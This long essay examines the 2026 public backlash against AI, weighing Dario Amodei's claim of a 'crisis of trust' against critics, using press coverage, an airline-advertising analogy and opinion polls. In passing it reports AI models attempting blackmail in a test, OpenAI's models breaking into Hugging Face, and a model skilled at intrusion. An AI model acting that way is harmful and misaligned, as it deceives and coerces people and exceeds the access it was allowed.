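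| Report | Country | Date (2026) | Mentions Baker | Regulation dispute | Where the backlash is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 瓦砾村夫 | China | 16 August | Yes | Yes | United States |
| 中财网 | China | 17 August | As "investor" | Yes | United States |
| Zhitongcaijing | China | 17 August | As "Beck" | Yes | United States |
| Сизов | Ukraine | 18 August | Yes | Yes | United States |
| Begeek | France | 18 August | Yes | Yes | United States |
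| SUN MEDIA | Taiwan | 17 August | No | No | United States, through a poll |
| 凤凰网科技 | China | 17 August | No | No | No country given |
| Govorit Moskva | Russia | 17 August | No | No | No country given |
| RT en Español | Russia | 17 August | No | No | No country given |
| 박 | South Korea | 12 November | No | No | No country given |

A listener in Moscow or a reader in Madrid would therefore take Amodei to be describing people everywhere. He may be right, but a claim about people everywhere needs evidence from more than one country. None of the ten reports cited a survey from its own country. Only SUN MEDIA cited a poll, and it used Pew's figures for Americans. Below its report, Govorit Moskva's website linked to its own 2023 story about a poll in which 66% of Russians said they feared that scammers would use neural networks. Fear of scammers is little evidence of whether Russians trust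 the companies that build AI.

### Ownership and motive

The Russian state funds RT, but the texts give little support for reading a political purpose into what its Spanish service left out. RT en Español, Govorit Moskva and 中财网 all kept "governments" in Amodei's list of distrusted institutions, and Govorit Moskva, a Russian station, put it in its first sentence. Outlets in Russia and China that were protecting governments from criticism would have had an obvious reason to cut that word.

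RT en Español may have left out Baker and the dispute over regulation simply because its journalist read only Amodei's second post, the one about trust and cancer. That post mentions neither, and it is the only one the article links to.

This can't explain everything, because RT left out "totally on us", which is in the second post. RT also wrote that AI companies had not yet "fully" kept their promises, which is milder than what Amodei wrote. But an outlet that wanted to embarrass an American company would have had good reason to keep his admission as harsh as he made it.

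## Who agreed that distrust is the cause, and why?

The writers who praised Amodei's trust diagnosis meant quite different things by it. The warmest headline was on Benedict Collins's opinion piece of 26 August for TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, which ends by calling Amodei "exactly right". But Collins's reasons differ from Amodei's and are much less comfortable for Anthropic.

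### Collins on why AI deserves distrust

Collins first writes that AI companies had to persuade executives that an unproven technology was worth the money, and that several AI leaders did so by promising to replace workers and cut labour costs. He says some people still make this case in private. At an event he attended this year, senior managers applauded a speaker who predicted that superintelligence would eliminate up to half of the global workforce within ten years, and that the companies best placed to exploit this would gain unimaginable control and riches.

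Collins puts Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs in the same category. Collins overstates the forecast by omitting "entry-level", as Ma had done ten days earlier. Amodei now calls AI a multiplier of output, which Collins takes to mean getting more work out of people without paying them more.

Baker also objected to Amodei's public statements, but because he thought the warnings were frightening people. Collins instead treats the jobs forecast as part of a sales pitch. If he is right, a more cheerful tone won't help much while AI companies keep making that pitch to employers and investors. Anthropic was about to make it again. Two days after Collins's piece, Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026), in *Think people hate AI now?*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, passed on a report that the company would tell Wall Street its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. That figure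 counts all the paid work that Anthropic believes its models could take over.

Collins next argues that ordinary people have had little in return. Amodei agrees, having said that AI companies hadn't delivered on their promises. Collins adds that nobody has yet seen results from Anthropic's work in biology and medicine either.

He then turns to surveillance and war, where AI is already heavily used. The American company Flock sells AI-powered cameras that track number plates across the country. They are meant to help police follow suspects' cars across jurisdictions, but Collins writes that officers have used them to stalk former partners and monitor colleagues. Some automated traffic systems have fined the owners of the wrong vehicles, who then had to prove their innocence in court. The US military and police forces also rely on AI from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Collins asks whether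 people are wrong to be suspicious, given all this. His answer, in the line under his headline, is that AI has a crisis of trust "because it can't be trusted".

Amodei, by contrast, thinks the distrust is older than AI. If he is right, people would have been suspicious of AI no matter who built it or how they behaved. Collins blames what AI companies and their customers have done with the technology. The difference matters for Anthropic because a company is at fault only for distrust it caused. Amodei accepted fault for the undelivered promises, but not for the sales pitch or the surveillance.

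Collins gives good reasons to distrust AI, but he doesn't show that these are the reasons people have. Someone could, for example, dislike AI intensely without ever having heard of Palantir. Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash* offers him some support, since it describes residents filling normally empty council meetings to object to data centres and to surveillance systems like Flock's. That suggests some people see the two as one intrusion by the tech industry, but it doesn't show how many.

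The headline also changes whom people distrust. Amodei named companies, governments and the tech industry. In TechRadar's headline, people think that governments are using AI against them. This fits the part of the article about police cameras but leaves out the AI companies, which Collins does include in his text. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, left out governments instead and told its readers that Amodei was explaining why Americans distrust Big Tech.

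Collins doesn't discuss Baker, so his "exactly right" isn't a judgment on the dispute. His readers wouldn't know that Amodei blamed distrust when responding to an accusation against himself.

### Wilkins and Servan on the word "trust"

In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026), published two days before Collins's piece, Joe Wilkins of the technology site Futurism mocks executives for talking about trust at all. He thinks political strategists and financiers understand how angry people are, and only AI executives do not. In his view, AI is making everybody's life worse for the benefit of a few very powerful corporations, and data centres are nearly impossible to live next to. He says executives would rather call this a problem of trust, "an entirely subjective concept" that they expect to overcome with "a little razzle-dazzle".

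Wilkins's main example is Mark Zuckerberg, who had published a 6,500-word essay on the good that AI will do. Zuckerberg complained in it that many AI developers are too full of doom, which Wilkins took as a likely jab at Amodei. Wilkins found Zuckerberg's promises hard to reconcile with life inside Meta, where the chief technology officer had recently berated an employee.

The line about razzle-dazzle doesn't work as a criticism of Amodei, who had said that a glitzy marketing campaign would fail. It fits Baker much better, since he wanted more positive advocacy. It also fits Paul Argenti, a corporate reputation expert at Dartmouth College. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Argenti said that "tech people have never been great communicators" and predicted that the first company to understand the power of corporate communication would win. He recalled an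 early Google advertisement in which a father writes messages to his daughter.

Wilkins's other point does apply to Amodei. Calling the backlash a crisis of trust describes people's attitudes and leaves open whether anyone has harmed them. A person whose electricity bill has gone up may trust the company and still want the money back. In an earlier article, *Tech CEOs Confused by Why Everybody Hates AI So Much*, Wilkins listed harms of this kind, including ruined education and the use of AI to generate military targets. He also wrote that AI makes it impossible to find a new job, which is an exaggeration.

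Collins and Wilkins both think that AI has so far served the powerful better than the public, and that people have noticed. But Collins says Amodei is exactly right about trust, while Wilkins thinks talk of trust is an evasion. They disagree mostly about what "trust" means.

Jordan Servan, writing for Begeek, sided with Amodei more plainly than either of them. He wrote that Amodei "vise juste" (is on target) and called his reading of the backlash broader and "franchement plus intéressante" (frankly more interesting). Servan liked that it makes the problem much bigger than data centres. He offered no evidence for it, however, and its breadth makes it hard to test, because decades of distrust could explain hostility to almost anything a large company does.

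Amodei had told Baker that the undelivered promises were "the criticism you should be making", rather than "all this stuff about messaging and marketing". Servan saw that Amodei was trying to make the debate less about motives and more about results. He seems to have approved, but he also noticed that Amodei was choosing what people should criticize him for.

### Newton's column on side effects

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, made a more detailed case that people object to what AI is doing to them. He wrote his column, *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, around the start of July, about six weeks before the exchange between Amodei and Baker, so it is not a response to either of them. He was reacting to a newspaper article in which Sam Altman promised cures and abundance, and he imagined the people of the world asking, "what benefits?"

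Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In another Platformer column, *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, he adds that he doesn't consult his fiancé about what he writes or show him pieces before they are published. The connection matters because an account of the backlash that blames bills and prices, and passes over executives' warnings, suits Anthropic. But Newton wrote before the dispute began, so he could not have been taking Amodei's side in it, and he blames an industry that includes Anthropic.

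The column is about externalities, the costs that a business imposes on outsiders. Newton concedes that complaints about data centres' water use have often been overstated, but he takes others seriously: higher electricity bills for local residents, tax breaks that leave less money for public services, greenhouse gas emissions, and constant low-frequency vibrations that cause insomnia and headaches.

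He then argues that the costs have begun to affect people who live nowhere near a data centre. The AI industry is taking most of the supply of memory and storage chips, and the shortage has made other electronics more expensive. Apple had raised MacBook and iPad prices by as much as 25%, and Microsoft was adding $100 to $150 to Xbox prices.

Newton is more careful than Wilkins about jobs. He wrote that there was clearly no AI jobs crisis, with American unemployment steady at 4.3%. But he cited new payroll data on 4.6 million workers from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In that data, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year, while employment in those jobs across all ages had shrunk by only 0.2%.

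The companies were offering to cover increases in electricity rates and were paying to retrain workers, and Newton didn't accuse them of ignoring these problems. He argued that the costs were growing faster than the plans to deal with them and that the industry should soon pay a larger share, an argument that doesn't depend on people distrusting anyone.

### What each explanation predicts

The phrase "crisis of trust" can therefore blur three explanations. Amodei's is *inherited distrust*: people were already suspicious of companies, governments and the tech industry, and became suspicious of AI too when it arrived. Collins's is *earned distrust*: AI firms and the organisations that use their products have behaved in ways that deserve suspicion. Newton and Wilkins describe *concrete harms*, which aren't really about trust, because people can object to a harm whatever they think of the company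 causing it. All three could be partly true, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | Who should dislike AI most | How a well-behaved AI company should fare | What should reduce the hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited distrust | People who distrust institutions in general | Hardly better than its rivals | A slow recovery of trust in business and government |
| Earned distrust | People who know what AI firms have done | Clearly better than its rivals | Better conduct, kept up for years |
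| Concrete harms | People who pay higher bills or lose work | No better, if it causes the same harm | Compensation, or an end to the harm |

Some evidence for inherited distrust comes from outside AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses electricity transmission lines as a "control group". It argues that power lines have almost no downsides and yet poll about as badly as coal plants, which poison the people around them. If Americans object even to power lines, some of their hostility to data centres may have little to do with what data centres do. But this supports a wider claim than Amodei's, because people may simply dislike having anything built. The post lists that as a cause alongside distrust of AI, tech companies and big money.

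Masley, a blogger who has written at length about data centres, also sees distrust in the debate. He noticed that many people treat their local politicians as accomplices who only want the tax revenue, and he called this distrust of local government "shocking". His views and Collins's are both consistent with Amodei's point about distrust, but Masley thinks much of the distrust is mistaken, while Collins thinks it is justified. Amodei didn't say whether he thought it was justified.

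Inherited distrust doesn't easily explain the timing of the backlash. If the suspicion is decades old, people should have distrusted AI from the start, but Newton recalls that they first reacted to ChatGPT with wonder, which turned into anger over three and a half years. Wilkins likewise remembers Americans being excited about new technology. In a July opinion column, Branch (2026) wrote that tech chiefs had "destroyed any grace the public was willing to lend", which implies that the public once had some goodwill toward them. An old distrust might explain why people turned against AI so quickly once something set them off, but we would still need to know what that was.

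Branch thinks the tech chiefs caused the distrust themselves. The column describes Silicon Valley's relationship with the public as purely extractive and quotes Altman's remark that training a human also takes a lot of energy, and about 20 years of food. Conservative outlets carried similar arguments. The Federalist's *Tech Firms Brought Data Center Hate Upon Themselves* (2026) accuses tech leaders of answering every reasonable concern, whether about power bills, water or jobs that may not outlast construction, by saying they know better. The Daily Wire's *Why Silicon Valley's Data Center Message Is All Wrong* blames developers who relied on secrecy and political connections to get projects approved and sought subsidies behind closed doors.

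Anthropic is a useful test of whether AI companies earn distrust through their conduct. Collins relates that it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost the contract. Yet in a CNBC poll of young Americans that Common Dreams cited, more than two-thirds distrusted Amodei, and more than two-thirds also distrusted the head of Palantir. If the public judged each company by its conduct, Amodei should be trusted far more than the head of Palantir.

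In *Dario takes it on the chin*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, says that Amodei gained goodwill by standing up to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, and then lost most of it. If so, distrust could still be the cause. Marcus was writing after Amodei refused to back the industry's campaign for open-weight models. Many people found Amodei's explanation tone-deaf and self-serving, partly because it had just been reported that Anthropic had destroyed rare books in bulk to extract their contents. Marcus's account may fit people who follow the industry, but most young Americans have probably never heard of the letter about open-weight models or the Pentagon dispute, and judge AI companies as a group.

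Inherited distrust is also hard to separate from earned distrust. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, blames the backlash partly on "enshittification", slang for online services getting worse as their owners squeeze more money out of users. Google and Meta ran such services for years and now build AI, so they earned any distrust that resulted. Anthropic, founded in 2021, can fairly say it inherited the problem. Amodei's diagnosis is therefore more accurate for his own company than for most of its big rivals.

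The evidence on whether concrete harms cause the opposition to data centres is mixed. Political scientists and organisers who spoke to Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, attributed it to recurring local grievances, such as electricity bills, noise and tax breaks, and listed distrust of tech companies among them. But if local grievances were the main cause, people who live near data centres should dislike them most. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports Pew's finding that living near an existing or planned data centre makes little difference to people's views. Jackson and colleagues likewise point out that a majority of people hate data centres, even though the centres have little material effect on the vast majority.

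The Daily Wire suggests that people who are anxious about unemployment and social control can project those fears onto "a windowless building down the road", so the harm would be real to them without being local. Jackson and colleagues think jobs will matter far more than data centres in the end. They warn of much greater anger if AI puts large numbers of people out of work, which they say hasn't happened yet. Most people who fear for their jobs are therefore reacting to a harm they expect, and the heads of AI companies are among those who told them to expect it. Axios wrote in June that tech leaders' warnings of mass job loss were "handing critics more ammunition".

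## Does talk of AI's dangers make the public like AI less?

Baker never explained why a warning from an AI executive should do so much harm. Ten days after the exchange, Gioino (2026), a news editor at Fortune, offered an explanation in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. She compares Anthropic with the airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, and thinks the AI industry may need to learn the same thing.

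### The airline analogy

She argues that the word "safety" brings danger to mind, even when the speaker means to reassure people. She takes this idea from the linguist George Lakoff, whose 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant* is named after an instruction that nobody can obey, because hearing it makes you picture an elephant. She also cites airlines, which found that talk of safety reminded passengers of crashes. They dropped it from their marketing and left it to the compulsory briefing on board, which they have turned into songs and short films. She concludes that when Anthropic keeps presenting itself as the safe AI company, people hear that AI is unsafe and blame the whole industry.

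Gioino accepts that the safety talk has worked on some people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is modelled on the tiers that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors saw that policy and Amodei's public warnings as signs of diligence. But she thinks these people would always have trusted Anthropic's motives, and that the same message may be turning ordinary users against AI. Her explanation improves on Baker's because it gives a company a reason to keep repeating something that hurts its industry, which is that its best customers like hearing it.

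Gioino's best example is a television advertisement from Anthropic called "There's hope in hard questions". It opens on a burning house, then shows facial recognition scanning a crowd, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asks, among other things, whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Gioino believes that general viewers mainly remembered a dystopia that all the AI companies were bringing about together.

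She may be right about the advertisement, but she cites no survey of people who watched it, and Altman runs Anthropic's main rival. The polls in her article show that people distrust AI, which nobody in this dispute denies. Lakoff's elephant shows that a word can put a picture in someone's head, but the picture may not change what they think, and the word adds little if they already had the picture. Her case therefore depends heavily on the airline example.

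### What airlines really did

Gioino credits the historian Richard Popp with finding that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against any hint of danger. Their advertisements were not to show mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work. A summary from Popp's department at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, describes his study a little differently. According to the summary, mid-century advertisers thought of the fear of flying as feminine and a sign of an immature mind, and tried to calm it, "sometimes, not so subtly", which implies that they hadn't stopped mentioning it altogether.

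A 1930s report in Time magazine does support what she said about the mountains. American Airlines had begun advertising a "Low-Level Airway" to California through southern sunshine. W. A. Patterson, the president of United Air Lines, took this as a hint that his own route over the Rockies was dangerous, and two weeks later he bought a large advertisement disputing the facts. Time explained that airlines customarily never fed the fear of flying, because customers who heard that one airline was risky might take the train instead of another airline. The two presidents then had dinner and made peace. American would probably go back to advertising speed, comfort and hostesses.

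That is very close to what Baker and Gioino fear, which is that one firm's talk of danger will drive customers away from all of them. But Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, writes that airline advertisements in the 1920s and 1930s often mentioned safety, because airlines had to persuade people to try something unproven. *Why safety isn't safe*, a post on the airline advertising blog Fly the Branded Skies, agrees and explains how frightened people were. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, which would be about 7,000 a year at today's passenger numbers. In 1942 the marketing professor John H. Frederick reported that surveys found fear was the main reason people didn't fly, well ahead of cost. He advised the airlines to pool their money and inform the public.

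When flying was new and dangerous, airlines hid the mountains and boasted about their safety records. AI today is more like flying in 1929 than in 2026. Modern airlines don't need to talk about safety because almost everyone already believes that planes rarely crash.

Gioino's other historical example is Pan Am. The airline ran a reassuring advertising campaign in the 1980s while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Gioino cites the aviation security expert Glen Winn as saying that the disaster convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe" permanently. Linshi told the same story eleven years earlier, but quoted Winn making a more modest point, that Pan Am had advertised itself as "not only the safest, but also the most secure" and that airlines had since been careful about their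 wording.

The dates don't fit neatly either. The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), an article for the public relations trade, appeared within months of the Lockerbie bombing. In it, Bill Jackman of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, already called it historically unusual for an airline to talk about safety by itself. Some airlines did so after the bombing. According to *Fly the Branded Skies*, the head of American Airlines said in 1991 that he was ready to compete on safety, and USAir advertised new safety measures after a string of crashes. Kiwi International, a discount airline, boasted of a "perfect safety record" a few years before regulators shut it down for safety violations.

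The Holmes Report gives two reasons for the airlines' silence. Passengers who keep hearing that a plane is safe start to wonder why anyone needs to tell them. And if an airline spends millions on saying it is safe and then one of its planes crashes, it also loses its credibility. Pan Am is an example of the second, because the bombing broke a promise the company had made in its advertisements. Its conduct afterwards made things worse. A crisis management veteran said in The Holmes Report's *TV Docudrama Reopens Pan Am's Wounds* (1991) that the company seemed to be disclaiming fault because making the airline safe would cost too much.

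Unlike Pan Am, which told people they would be fine, Amodei warns that things could go badly wrong, so a disaster would make him look right. But Anthropic, like Pan Am, claims to be more careful than its competitors. If one of its own models caused a disaster, that claim would hurt the company far more than any of Amodei's essays on risk would.

Gioino could have used a better precedent for her case than Pan Am. In April 1967 Pacific Air Lines ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* by the comedian Stan Freberg, who wanted to bring some honesty to the business. The airline's attempt at candour brought it notoriety. The blog Fly the Branded Skies calls it the stupidest airline advertisement ever produced, and within days the vice president of marketing and the director of advertising had lost their jobs over it. The blog reports how the airline's management reacted but gives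 no passenger figures. It also rejects the popular story that the advertisement bankrupted the airline, which merged with two others for unrelated reasons.

### Who talks about danger if the companies don't?

Airlines didn't mention crashes in their advertisements, but other people discussed them in public. Investigators found that the Lockerbie bomb was inside a radio-cassette player, in a suitcase checked in at Malta and transferred to the flight without its owner, as Fortune (2026) recalled in a September article on airport security. Congress took statements on aviation security from bereaved relatives, regulators and American Airlines' security director. A presidential commission made recommendations, and a 1990 law put them into effect, according to Victims of Pan Am Flight 103's *Aviation Security*.

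According to The Holmes Report, the airlines' trade association spent much of its effort publicising government statistics on flight safety because, as Jackman explained, a third party's endorsement is more credible. Al Becker of American Airlines said, "What you do about safety is you do it; you don't talk about it," which is good advice for a company whose passengers know that someone else inspects the planes.

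AI companies had no such body to speak for them in August 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI itself gave the public much of the news about its response. Three days after Amodei's posts, Kahn reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. OpenAI also said that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks by the company's own standards. People would have read this news even if Amodei had talked only about medicine all summer.

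The airlines' silence didn't keep their passengers calm either. In a 1989 poll that The Holmes Report cites, 64% of Americans thought flying had become less safe over the previous five years, and only 20% thought it had improved. When asked why, 72% pointed to ageing aircraft and 70% to poor maintenance, neither of which the airlines were advertising. Jackman complained that reporters had begun to cover even small incidents.

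The airlines could also keep everybody quiet more easily, because two company presidents could settle the matter over dinner. If an AI chief executive stopped mentioning danger, employees, former employees and university scientists would still talk about it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's founders, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

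Public fear could hurt AI companies more than it hurt airlines, which favours Baker. The Holmes Report found no sign that frightened Americans were flying less, presumably because they still wanted to get where they were going. Gioino likewise notes that people use AI more and more while saying they don't trust it. But AI companies also need towns to accept data centres, and a resident who votes against one gives up very little. Fear could therefore block a data centre even if people keep using AI.

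British Airways is perhaps the most useful model in the comparison. Its American spokesman, John Lampl, told The Holmes Report that the company didn't discuss its safety problems externally, but that when something went wrong on a journey, staff told the passengers what it was and what they were doing about it. He thought most passengers appreciated the honesty. Anthropic could do something similar by dropping the tombstones from its advertisements while Amodei goes on answering questions about risk truthfully. Gioino's argument is fairly persuasive about the advertisements but much weaker about the essays and interviews that Baker had complained about.

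### "Fear-based marketing"

Others had made Baker's complaint before him. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave only selected partners access. Shortly afterwards Amodei repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis". Axios reported that month that Altman had called this "fear-based marketing" and added that doomerism hadn't helped. Altman made the accusation on the *Core Memory* podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

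The phrase contains two accusations, that Anthropic plays up danger to sell its models and that this gives AI a bad name. Either could be true without the other, since a sincere warning could still put people off and the public might never notice a sales trick.

The accusation of a sales trick looks weak in the case of Mythos. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the partners who agreed to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Those companies employ people who can tell a real threat from a stunt. But Anthropic also gave the participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos, which is a good way to introduce a product to very large customers. The announcement could therefore be marketing even if the danger is real. By August, OpenAI was describing its own unreleased model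 as a critical risk, so Altman's phrase would have applied about as well to his own company.

Axios objected to a different message, that people must adopt AI or be left behind. It mentioned a 20-year-old university student who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics. It warned companies against making customers feel they must buy the product or face severe economic distress. Paul Argenti, the reputation expert, thought Google and Microsoft had an advantage because of their "more savvy" communications strategies.

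Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs is a warning, but some people also hear it as that kind of threat. It probably does more to make people dislike AI than anything he has written about catastrophe, because it concerns their own salaries and because he sells the software that would do their work. Avoiding the word "safety" wouldn't help with this.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI through his company DeepLearning.AI, makes the case against warnings more carefully. His undated letter to readers, *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, doesn't mention Baker or Amodei's posts. It cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. Ng blames part of the American distrust on "hype about AI's danger". He says much of it comes from leading AI companies that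 compare their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He also blames journalists. He writes that Anthropic's researchers worked hard to corner a model until it tried blackmail, but the television programme *60 Minutes* left many viewers thinking that the model had done it spontaneously.

Ng still tells everyone who works in AI to "speak truthfully about both benefits and harms", and he lists deepfakes and biased or inaccurate answers among the harms. That rule requires Amodei to warn of a catastrophe if he sincerely believes AI could cause one. The two men agree about honesty but disagree about how dangerous AI is, and advice on communication can't settle that disagreement.

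Ng does not show that the hype caused the distrust, either. One of the Edelman figures he quotes is slight evidence against it. Among Americans who rarely use AI, 70% gave lack of trust as a reason, but only 12% said the technology intimidated them. Ng also has a stake, as he suspects that some of the people spreading fear are lobbying for laws against open-source competitors.

### Has candour earned Amodei any trust?

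Amodei answers that candour about risks is at least as good for trust as silence. Commentators gave this claim little support. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation but offered no opinion of his own on the messaging. Wilkins thought cheerful messaging would fail, but that doesn't imply that gloomy messaging works.

More than three in four young Americans polled by CNBC distrust Amodei, compared with about 70% for Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). If frankness about risk earned trust, Amodei should have done better than Zuckerberg, who wrote an essay on AI's benefits.

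But the gap is small, and the survey can't show how young people would have felt about him if he had spent years avoiding the subject. It does suggest that any goodwill gained by candour is too small to notice, at least among the young.

### The warning that went viral

On Tuesday 8 September, three and a half weeks after Amodei's posts, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about four months. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and had no plans to leave, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

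Coxon wasn't saying anything new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with earlier ones by more senior people. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma's post drew about a million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion on data centres went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. By September people were already angry with the industry and ready to believe the worst of it.

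This order of events weakens the messaging claim, because warnings of extinction should have reached a mass audience before Americans turned against data centres. The warning that reached by far the most people came six months after opinion had turned. Axios also observed that until Coxon's resignation, much of the backlash had been about tangible problems: lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

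It doesn't completely clear Amodei, because lost jobs are on that list and he had been predicting them loudly. Axios also notes that he and others had been giving its reporters warnings like Coxon's for years, so some of the fear could have built up slowly. Lichtenberg describes a way this might happen, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". The more people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems to them, so more of them repeat it, whether or not it is true. This gives Baker a better mechanism than the one he offered, though it makes Amodei only one of many people giving such warnings. It also means that 142 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

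Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been among Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "scary as hell" and said that guardrails were needed. Democrats renewed their calls for regulation. So talk of danger can influence Congress, at least when Congress is already nervous, and Axios points out that the Hugging Face attack had rattled Washington beforehand. Сизов links to a June TechCrunch article suggesting that Anthropic's safety warnings had backfired when the government cut off the company's most powerful model. But neither politicians' reactions nor view counts show whether the public came to like AI less.

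Amodei did the opposite of what Baker had advised. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview CBS News published on 13 September, he said "We need to slow down" and "For too long the industry lied" about the risks.

Amodei had little choice about the substance. His head of alignment research had just given odds in public, so a soothing answer from him would have looked like a cover-up. The honesty claim is most convincing in situations like this. But telling television viewers that the industry lied is also likely to make them distrust it, and most of them won't make an exception for Anthropic. Amodei had said in August that distrust was the root of the problem, and he was now giving people another reason for it, even if what he said was true.

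### Every pitch sounds suspicious

Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public opinion and said they had been worried even before Coxon resigned. They didn't know how to present the benefits of AI while horror stories filled the news. Their worst fear was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections.

The article explains why neither Baker's advice nor Amodei's was likely to help AI companies. If a company tells Americans that today's AI will transform their lives, many of them think of the chatbot they use for emails and doubt the claim. If it tells them that tomorrow's AI will be vastly more powerful and perhaps catastrophic, they ask why it is racing to build it. When a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get there sooner, critics see the warning as either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing.

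Being more honest about the danger makes people more likely to ask why Anthropic is building AI, but doesn't answer the question. Elon Musk had said much the same in July about Mythos. A change in behaviour might answer it, which is one reason Amodei's call for a slowdown matters here. If a company says AI is dangerous and then carries on at full speed, people may suspect it doesn't mean it, whereas slowing down would at least be consistent with the warning.

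The criticism of Amodei's tone continued, and was less friendly than Baker's had been. On 5 October, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Anthropic went public in mid-November. On November 25, a day when its shares dipped below their first-day price, Amodei responded to an Axios report about a split among AI executives over how much control people should hand to machines. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans such as "human control and agency", or insist that AI should be just a tool, without making their products any different.

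This was his August argument against glitzy marketing, now aimed at competitors whose message was more reassuring than his. In the remarks Mills quotes, he named no product that failed the test, and listeners could fairly ask what Anthropic's own products do differently. The slogans may not reassure anybody, because if Gioino is right about the elephant, a company that keeps promising to leave humans in control is reminding people that they might lose control.

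## What do surveys and experiments say about why people distrust AI?

Amodei's critics and defenders quoted many of the same polls, and their figures were mostly accurate. But the pollsters mainly asked people how they felt about AI, and we can't learn much from the answers about why they felt that way.

### What the quoted polls measured

The Pew figures that The Next Web quoted came from a June 2025 survey. Two days after The Next Web's report, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) updated them. Pew asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

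The Next Web compared its figure with 37% in 2021. The full results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that Pew's question was worded differently that year, but this hardly matters because the current wording produced almost the same answer in December 2022. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
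|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came in the eight months before August 2023. Overall concern has barely moved since then, but only because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 was offset by a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64.

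The Pew figures that Gioino cited in Fortune came from another survey, one of Pew's own. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly. Only 16% expected it to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, though 23% expected a positive effect on themselves.

Gioino was also right about Gallup. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, reported that 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Among adults of all ages, 39% said so, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% who said so in 2023.

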